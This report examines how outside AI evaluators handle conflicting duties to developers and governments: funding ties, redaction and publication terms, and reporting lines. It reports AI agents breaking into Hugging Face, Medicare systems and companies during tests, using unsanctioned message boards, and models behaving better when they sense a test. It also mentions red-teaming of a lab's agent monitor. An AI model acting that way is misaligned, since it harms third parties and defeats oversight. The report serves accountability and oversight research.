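# Reporting Lines and Conflicts of Interest for AI Evaluators Who Serve Both Developers and Governments

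## Outside evaluators and the duties they owe to developers and governments

Outside evaluators test frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their time, but are not part of the companies that build them (developers, or labs). Developers test their own models first. An evaluator repeats some of those tests, adds its own, or reviews the developer's reasons for deciding that a model was safe enough to use or sell. Outside evaluation is a young field. METR, a nonprofit and now one of the best-known evaluators, announced in December 2023 that it was becoming a separate organisation, and the British government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) the same year. Many evaluators have clients, funders or partners among both developers and governments. An evaluator that learns something alarming about a model may therefore have promised a developer confidentiality while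 also promising to keep a government informed.

### What evaluators do, and who wants it done

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* is a fair guide to the methods. The cheapest is a bank of questions, with a second language model grading the answers against an expert's marking scheme. In an agent test, the evaluator connects the model to software tools and sets it a longer task, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Red-teaming means trying, as an adversary would, to make a system fail or cause harm, and it requires specialists with time to spend on one model. Uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using only older tools such as internet search, are slower still. UK AISI planned to begin with light automated tests, taking one to two weeks including the report, and to follow them with heavier tests of up to several weeks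 if the first results looked worrying. Evaluators often work against a launch date, so they can end up reporting problems when the developer has the least time to deal with them.

Some evaluators test a developer's internal safeguards as well as its models. According to METR's *Updates*, in 2026 one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new vulnerabilities.

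Developers have practical reasons to use outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explained in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that an outsider can check whether the company's own tests hold up, study the same question with different methods, or bring knowledge that the company lacks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave another reason in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to answer publicly for its decisions but cannot publish everything behind them, since some of the material would help criminals or competitors. So it shows the material to evaluators and has them publish their conclusions. This helps the company only if readers believe the evaluator would report bad news as readily as good.

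Governments need to prepare for what models will make possible, and UK AISI points out that state testers can also draw on national security information. But governments mostly lack the power to require testing. In *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), The Star reported that they had largely not built review systems for AI like those for new drugs and cars. Safety testing still depends on developers volunteering, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). An official who presses a developer too hard risks losing access to its models.

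### Private evaluators and government institutes

UK AISI is an outside evaluator in that it is separate from the developers and depends on them for access. OpenAI, for example, gave it unreleased safeguard prototypes and test models without guardrails, CyberScoop reported. But UK AISI is also part of the state, as is CAISSI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department that began as the US AI Safety Institute and was then called CAISI. UK AISI answers to ministers, and CAISSI to their American equivalents. UK AISI receives £66 million a year in public money, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. When such an institute learns something, part of the government already knows it, but it remains an open question whether other parts of government, and which ones, or the public will be told.

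UK AISI has published results unfavourable to a developer. On 28 September 2026, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute also has ties to the industry. Leung once led the governance team at OpenAI, and OpenAI and Microsoft support the institute's Alignment Project, a research programme, according to the UK government.

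A private evaluator, which may be a charity, a start-up or an arm of a consultancy, does not report to a minister. It can turn down a government's request, and it has to find its own funding. Any duties it owes a government come from agreements it has signed or laws that bind it.

### How an evaluator comes to owe duties to both

An evaluator's clearest duties come from its contracts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and red-teaming, leads a three-year contract for the European Commission's AI Office on whether models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It has agreed to brief the Commission regularly on new models and incidents (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). SecureBio, a specialist in biological threats, shares that contract and won an earlier one from the American centre (SecureBio, 2026).

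Developers also pay for tests. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, discloses when it does so, and never makes payment depend on the results. *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* (Holmes) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, a security start-up. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads that work.

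Grants create a looser tie. A grantee may owe its funder little more than a progress report, though it will usually want another grant. UK AISI funds METR and FAR.AI, and FAR.AI thanked it in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Open Philanthropy, a large private grantmaker, recommended $4 million over three years for SecureBio. Its *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a start-up grant to Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme (covertly pursue their own aims).

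An access agreement can bind an evaluator with no payment at all. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses their models free of charge. Yet when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic held the right to veto publication. (It let the review through and cut nothing.)

Evaluators on secondment, or loan to another organisation, also take on duties to their host workplace. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. METR still employs them, but they presumably follow Anthropic's security rules.

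Law is so far the weakest source of evaluators' duties. The EU's AI Act charges the AI Office with evaluating general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and the Office has contracted part of this work to private evaluators. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the proposed FRONTIER Act would make independent verification a separate field, and compared it to financial auditing. For now, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge leaves much to the companies' discretion.

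### Who works for whom

Most evaluators openly list both developers and governments as clients. Irregular describes its work for developers and its partnership with the UK government in *Introducing Frontier AI Security*. FAR.AI's *From Discovery to Deployment* lists its red-teaming of OpenAI's GPT-5 alongside its work with UK AISI and an American testing consortium. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025 and advice to governments in 2026. Faculty displays praise for its red-teaming from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also built an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026).

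Scale AI serves both developers and the government under one agreement, made with the American centre when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. A developer can test a model with Scale, using methods that Scale and the government wrote together, and then chooses whether the government sees the results.

| Evaluator | Known work for developers | Known work for governments | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
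| METR, nonprofit | Pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon | Contract with the European AI Office; partner of UK AISI | Donors, including UK AISI; a small part from the European contract; free model use from developers, no money |
| Apollo Research, public benefit corporation | Evaluations for all major labs, by its own account | Advises governments | Start-up grant from Open Philanthropy; payer for the developer work not stated |
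| SecureBio | Pre-release tests, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Contracts with the European Commission and the American centre | Some developers, for the cost of a test; both governments; Open Philanthropy |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Red-teaming for OpenAI; embedded evaluation of Anthropic | Early warning system for the National Health Service | Anthropic pays Accenture for the embedded work, as Stanciuc reported |
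| FAR.AI, nonprofit | Red-teaming of GPT-5 | Leads a European Commission contract; works with UK AISI | The Commission; foundations; UK AISI |
| Irregular, start-up | Tests for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Partner of the UK government on cyber capabilities | Customers; $80 million from investors |
| Scale AI, company | Tests open to any developer | Joint test methods with the American centre | Not stated in its announcement of the agreement |

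The gaps are in the last column. Apollo lists its work for developers without saying who paid for it. At the end of 2024, it was still seeking large, recurring philanthropic gifts (Apollo Research, 2024). It has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and released a monitoring tool, so its income has probably changed. Scale AI announced its agreement with the government without saying who would pay for the tests.

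A conflict of interest is a payment, tie or second duty that could bias an evaluator's judgement or reporting. By that definition, every row of the table contains at least one conflict, though this does not prove that anyone's judgement has been biased. Accenture's conflict is unusually clear because it evaluates Anthropic and also helps businesses adopt Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Ties to governments also count. METR, for example, would find it awkward to report a finding that embarrassed UK AISI.

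*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to develop tests. A government can build them itself, work with a contractor, fund a third party by grant, or leave the job to the AI company. Some organisations fit more than one of these categories. FAR.AI is a contractor to the Commission and a grantee of UK AISI, and each body might expect to hear from it first.

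Conflicts of interest can grow into capture, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of its sponsor or the body it oversees. This can happen without any single payment causing it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators share funders and exchange staff with one another and with industry. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports similar complaints about METR, which replies that it takes no funding from frontier labs.

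### Four kinds of finding

A finding is anything an evaluator learns that bears on risk. Sorting findings by kind is useful because the party that can deal with one kind may be unable to deal with another.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, for a user or on its own. Tests by SecureBio, for example, showed that AI agents were increasingly able to do tasks that matter for biosecurity, both in computer-based design and in laboratory experiments. A developer can hold back its own model or add safeguards to it, but those steps don't cover other models. If other developers will soon reach the same capability, much of the useful response has to come from governments, which can tighten control of dangerous materials or prepare hospitals.

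CAISI's testers found flaws in an OpenAI agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf. CyberScoop reported that by combining the flaws with a known hijacking technique, researchers could take over another user's agent in half of their attempts. Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Only the developer can make such a repair, and telling anyone else before the flaw is fixed increases the risk of a leak.

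An incident is a harm or near miss that has already happened. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated the incident, and its president, Chris Painter, later gave written testimony to the US Senate. OpenAI could contain its agents, but Hugging Face had to secure its own systems, and only public authorities could compel either company to answer questions.

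The last kind is the false safety claim, in which a developer tells the public or a regulator that its model stays below some danger threshold and the evaluator's evidence shows otherwise. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes a much milder conflict, a disagreement over uncertain evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It did not accuse Anthropic of a falsehood. When a claim is false, the developer can correct it, but the developer also made the claim and stands to lose by correcting it, so a regulator, the company's board, or the public has to hear about it too.

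A single test result can reveal both a weak safeguard and a false safety claim. This happens when a filter fails a test after the developer has assured a regulator that it works. In that case, the evaluator should not report the result only to the engineers who can fix the filter.

### Who is told, when, and what stays confidential

A reporting line is the agreed or legally required route for getting an evaluator's findings to someone who can act on them. When UK AISI finds weak safeguards, it already reports them directly to the companies, which try to fix them. Reporting lines for embedded evaluators are much less developed. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

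Any reporting line must specify who learns of a finding, when they learn of it, and what stays confidential. An evaluator's duties to a developer and to a government can conflict on each of these points.

An evaluator's duties to developers and governments can conflict over who hears about a finding. An evaluator that owes a government briefings on new models may find a dangerous one while bound by confidentiality as tight as METR's strictest level, which allows only the researchers directly involved to know which developer they are working with (METR, 2026). The duties can also conflict over timing, since a developer with a broken safeguard wants silence until it has finished the repair, while a government whose staff use the product wants to hear the same day. They can conflict over confidentiality too, because an official may need the evidence that a developer wants to keep from its rivals.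 This could happen with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

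## What developers allow evaluators to publish

Anthropic could cut most of that evidence because METR had agreed beforehand to allow it. Evaluators who want access to non-public information have to sign such an agreement, and its wording determines how much of a finding they can disclose outside the company. Some agreements give the developer editorial control, which lets it decide what a published report says. Others only let it redact specific information before publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Neither statement rules out redaction, and a developer that can redact whatever it likes can shape a report nearly as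 much as one that edits it.

### The route from access to publication

OpenAI agreed at the outset of the Hugging Face investigation that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes them at length. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. As usual, METR took no payment. It valued its free use of OpenAI's models at about $400,000.

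The route begins with an agreement on access, in which the developer can refuse anything. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July 2026, a day after METR had published a list of what an outside investigation of such an incident should cover. Six of the questions closely matched items on that list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreed questions omitted three of METR's topics: whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' continued attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. Both sides also agreed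 to exclude the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

Limiting an evaluation's scope restricts what can be published even before any redaction, since an evaluator can't report on what it never examined. Readers know about the gaps in what METR examined only because METR had the right to list them.

Once a developer gives an evaluator access, the evaluator must keep what it sees confidential. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, and its staff refer to unreleased models by codename.

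The evaluator then writes a private draft. The developer has no veto over its contents, and a draft can lead the developer to grant more access. In its first report on the break-in, METR raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, and OpenAI invited the team back. After METR noted in its second report that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back again and supplied 1,196 agent transcripts, having earlier supplied about 285. METR (2025) describes a similar exchange over Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model might covertly work against the people using it. METR obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation, and both Anthropic's report and METR's review went through several revisions.

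Next, the developer checks the draft for mistakes, and the evaluator formally decides which corrections to accept. OpenAI had no editorial control over the Hugging Face report, but its comments went well beyond factual errors, and METR revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR relies on good working relationships with developers, and it knew that this report might discourage them from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident. It wrote that these considerations had affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A stricter contract would have helped only a little, because METR was partly restraining itself.

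Anthropic revised two of its risk reports in 2026 while METR was reviewing them. METR published a review of each version and recommended that readers use the review of the original. Without a published review of the original, a developer could fix a weak argument during the review process and leave no public record of the weakness.

After the check, the developer tells the evaluator what must be removed. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the Hugging Face report except the agreed description of scope and terms. This right could in principle cover the conclusions, since conclusions drawn from private evidence are also non-public, but OpenAI did not use it that way. METR's private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public version to thirty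 passages, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of one agent's name.

The evaluator then tells readers about the cuts. METR agreed with OpenAI on how to describe each one, and summarized them on the report's first page by stating that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important, but OpenAI's staff would probably notice if the statement were false, and METR's reputation depends on its accuracy.

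Because publication comes last, a veto over it can defeat all the evaluator's earlier rights. Anthropic had a veto over the review that METR published on 20 October 2026 but did not use it. METR followed another arrangement for a joint exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier that year. Each company received a private report and could approve which non-public evidence went into the public one, but none had editorial control (METR, 2026). A slow or reluctant company could therefore keep its private evidence out by doing nothing. This seems not to have weakened the result, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) contains the same kind of assurance as the Hugging Face report, covering all four companies.

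OpenAI also wrote its own account of the Hugging Face incident, drawing partly on METR's work. METR did not see that account before publication and did not check its claims. A reader who knows that outsiders investigated the incident could easily assume that they had also checked OpenAI's account.

### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

The September promises concerned embedded evaluators, who see far more than visitors do and so have more to reveal. On 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter with over 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and staff of METR, FAR.AI and SecureBio, all signing in a personal capacity. The letter sets five conditions:

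1. Evaluators should be independent of the company, disclose conflicts of interest and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements and let evaluators speak to the board without a filter.
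4. Companies should not retaliate, including by lawsuit, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue in such cases.
5. Evaluators should have access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The third condition also covers redaction, which it accepts only within a time limit and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. The time limit is useful because it stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely by never finishing its redactions. A developer could describe almost anything about how it trains models as intellectual property, so the strictness of the list depends largely on the word "critical", which the letter doesn't define.

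The letter cites AEF-1, a standard that sets out terms for outside evaluations, as an example of how to write down such conditions. It names METR, SecureBio and Transluce, another evaluator, as early adopters. METR adopted the standard with the four-company report, in which the companies approved the private evidence. An evaluator can evidently adopt the standard and still leave developers a good deal of control over evidence.

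On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that embedded evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The negotiators discussed having lab employees watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

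*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the account did not fit all its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) gives the same account of that reply. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

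Anthropic's reply matters more than the anonymous claims because the company itself confirmed that it can approve some reports. Approval of a whole report is editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had said a month earlier. A factual check would address Anthropic's reasonable worry that newcomers may misread what they see, without letting the company stop the report. New firms are also poorly placed to object, because they have no record of published criticism to point to and may badly need the first contract. Accenture, whose partnership was less than a month old, seems to be a newcomer in this sense, though it isn't clear that Anthropic had it in mind.

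According to Stan's article, a contract seen by Reuters states that labs already using it let evaluation firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. If so, evaluators would have much more freedom to publish than METR or Apollo has described. This also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's statement, in the same article, that it usually removes confidential details. The article may be summarizing a narrower term, such as one that lets evaluators publish conclusions drawn from confidential details. Without the contract's wording, the article's description is weak evidence that any lab has given up its right to redact.

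### The terms the companies accepted

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR's embedded team. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes them. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, material covered by attorney-client privilege, and information about the architecture of its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

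Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners in the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its power, because an examiner's requests for documents are backed by a regulator's legal authority, whereas METR's team is on site at Anthropic's invitation.

These terms are a clear improvement for METR on those for two documents it published three weeks later. For both its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and its review of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. The two documents came from a separate high-access assessment, so they do not contradict the October announcement, though its readers might have expected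 lighter redactions. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That aim does not obviously match the embedded team's example categories of customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Some of the evidence that Anthropic cut in November could appear in a later report if the full list of categories is as narrow as those examples, but little will change if it includes anything that might help a rival.

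OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, of which Apollo's are the most detailed. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on whether training gave models incentives to subvert their developers' intentions, and one on evaluations, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to assess them.

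Apollo accepted an unusual restriction that bars it from publishing information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The restriction has some merit, because an engineer may be wrong, or may speak more freely knowing that a stray remark won't appear in a public report. But an embedded evaluator will learn a good deal from such conversations, and some of it will be undocumented. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team ignored a warning from its own monitoring system, and Apollo finds no log of the warning, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish the claim. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to attest to something and how that limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse too often.

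Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts). METR chooses what to search for within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the collaboration goes on. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right, though the work may be useful.

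Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's 12 September promise of embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz grants may be true. The shortfall also limits what evaluators can publish, because an evaluator that receives selected material can report only on that material, whereas employee-level access would let it look for things the company did not think to show it.

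| Arrangement | Can the developer block the report? | What can the developer remove? | What can the evaluator say about the cuts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the Hugging Face break-in, August 2026 | No such right in METR's description | Any non-public information except scope and terms | Describes them in wording agreed with OpenAI; says whether other important cuts remain |
| METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | No such right in METR's description | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
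| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance | May describe them and say whether they were justified |
| New evaluators at Anthropic, as Stan reported | Yes, by withholding approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| Apollo embedded at OpenAI, from November 2026 | No such right in Apollo's description | Confidential information, including evidence; unattested staff remarks | How cuts and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
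| Conditions set by the AI Evaluator Forum | No | Only what protects listed critical interests, within a time limit | Should be open about access and terms |

### Redaction in METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go back to October 2025, so they show how redaction has worked over a year. In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. METR reads both the private and public versions, so it can judge whether the full argument holds up and whether the public version represents it fairly.

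For the 2025 pilot, Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR's review described the redactions and the company's case. METR (2025) noted that the public version contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited, including results of capability tests, a pilot alignment audit and the observed behaviour of released models. An outsider could therefore follow much of the reasoning without METR's help.

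Anthropic again gave METR an unredacted text for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In its summary, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which any reader could also observe.

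In a harsher review in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), repeated that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

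Anthropic controlled which private information METR could publish, but it allowed all of this, including METR's statements that the company had argued badly and miscounted a survey response. This is decent evidence that Anthropic does not use redaction to remove criticism, though it comes from a single evaluator whose work the company had reason to value. Readers also can't tell from the public record whether a developer discouraged a report or an evaluator softened one before anyone outside saw it.

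The November documents are a harder test because the gap between the private and public versions was part of the finding. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

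The public statement was true if the estimate was right, but it left out the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed that out. Anthropic let METR publish the comparison, along with the figure of 1.97. Unredacted access was very useful here, even though little of the underlying evidence was published with the conclusion.

METR could not publish all of its evidence, so it printed a table of important items that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without disclosing what Anthropic had asked METR to protect. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore risk more by taking METR's word than they would if the evidence clearly supported one conclusion, because another competent group might have interpreted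 the same material differently and no other group can publicly check.

### When trade secrets are also evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. Few evaluators would want to publish working instructions for an attack. Withholding commercial secrets is more contested, but publishing them would hurt the companies, which Reuters notes are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock market listings. There is also a safety argument for commercial secrecy. If Anthropic has found a way to speed up AI research, publishing the method would help every other developer do the same, including careless ones. As far as anyone can tell, developers make this argument sincerely. But secrecy also protects them from competitors, and an outsider who sees only the redacted page cannot tell whether safety or commercial advantage motivated the redaction.

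Developers also have reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, an organisation that holds the secrets of several leading labs is an attractive target, and a developer can reasonably ask how well it protects them.

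The proposals to stop evaluators from carrying secrets between labs have drawbacks. METR has staff inside Anthropic and agreed in November to assess OpenAI's largest training run. If a ban on serving two labs at once had applied to whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between them, and May's four-company report would have been impossible. The ban could instead apply to individual staff, with a barrier between teams. Having lab employees watch the evaluators would conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's request for candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and an engineer is less likely to admit a problem when a colleague is sitting in.

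The most serious objection came from a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs, who told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's own reports support this to varying degrees. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could withhold most of the raw reasoning that METR had quoted privately, because paraphrases and message counts were enough to explain what the agents did and why. METR also found no important cuts to the four-company report beyond those it had noted. The overlap caused trouble when METR asked how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the answer and nearly all the evidence for it are commercially valuable.

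What evaluators can publish probably depends as much on the subject of the evaluation as on the wording of the redaction clause. Redacting trade secrets often removes evidence about the pace of research, but evidence of misbehaviour or of a weak safeguard often remains. OpenAI's agreement with METR may be a mixed case, because the assessment is meant to detect misbehaviour inside a training run whose details OpenAI has strong reasons to keep secret.

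Agreeing in advance on fixed categories of information that can be cut prevents a developer from inventing a new reason for a cut after reading an unwelcome draft, but it doesn't help when the decisive evidence falls within a category that both sides accepted in good faith. The evaluator can then publish its conclusion, say that the supporting evidence is missing, and perhaps say that it disagrees with the cut, but readers can't check its reasoning.

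Other evaluators or the company's board could still check redacted evidence in private. The Forum's letter proposes that each company embed several evaluators, who would be free to say where their conclusions differ and to take findings to the board promptly and unfiltered. A second evaluator with the same access could report that it had read the redacted evidence and reached a different conclusion. The board could see what the company's managers had asked an evaluator to remove, and ask the managers why.

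## How findings reach a government

Some findings must reach a government as well as the developer and its board, and they often arrive late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two delays. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, but waited a month before telling the Australian government, which it did by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test run, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

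The outside lab in the Gemini case was well placed to see what had happened, because it was running the test. But no US federal law clearly requires even the developer to report a breakout (an AI system's escape from its test environment), and the reporting laws that do exist mostly bind developers. A private US evaluator's finding therefore generally reaches a government only if the developer treats it as reportable. There are some ways for a finding to reach a government without going through the developer. Narrow legal definitions also exclude some incidents that a developer would willingly report.

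### Tests that governments run themselves

Findings reach a government fastest when its own staff make them. In May 2026, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to give CAISI and UK AISI their models for testing before release, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Microsoft will work with CAISI to develop shared datasets and workflows for adversarial testing, and with UK AISI to study high-risk capabilities, safeguards, and how chatbots treat users in sensitive situations. As ITPro describes them, the agreements specify what the parties will study, but they set no deadline for reporting findings and don't name who must receive them.

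Under voluntary arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives two purposes for this work: to help governments understand the risks of AI, and to help developers make their systems more secure. The same finding can serve both purposes, so the institute has reason to report it to both the developer and the UK government.

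The institute then decides who else sees the finding. The Star reported that UK AISI works with Britain's national security agencies and keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power, and its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. It can publish quickly when it chooses to. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in global networks. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

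Private evaluators have no standing in these agreements. Scale AI comes closest through its agreement with the American centre, but under that agreement the developer decides whether the government sees the results.

The American system is also hard for outsiders to use because they can't read all of it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the Trump administration's framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that models cause before release. The White House planned not to publish the framework, and even the few companies it had consulted were essentially working from memory. An evaluator can't easily tell a developer that it has overlooked a duty when neither has the text.

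### The accord's reporting line stops at the board

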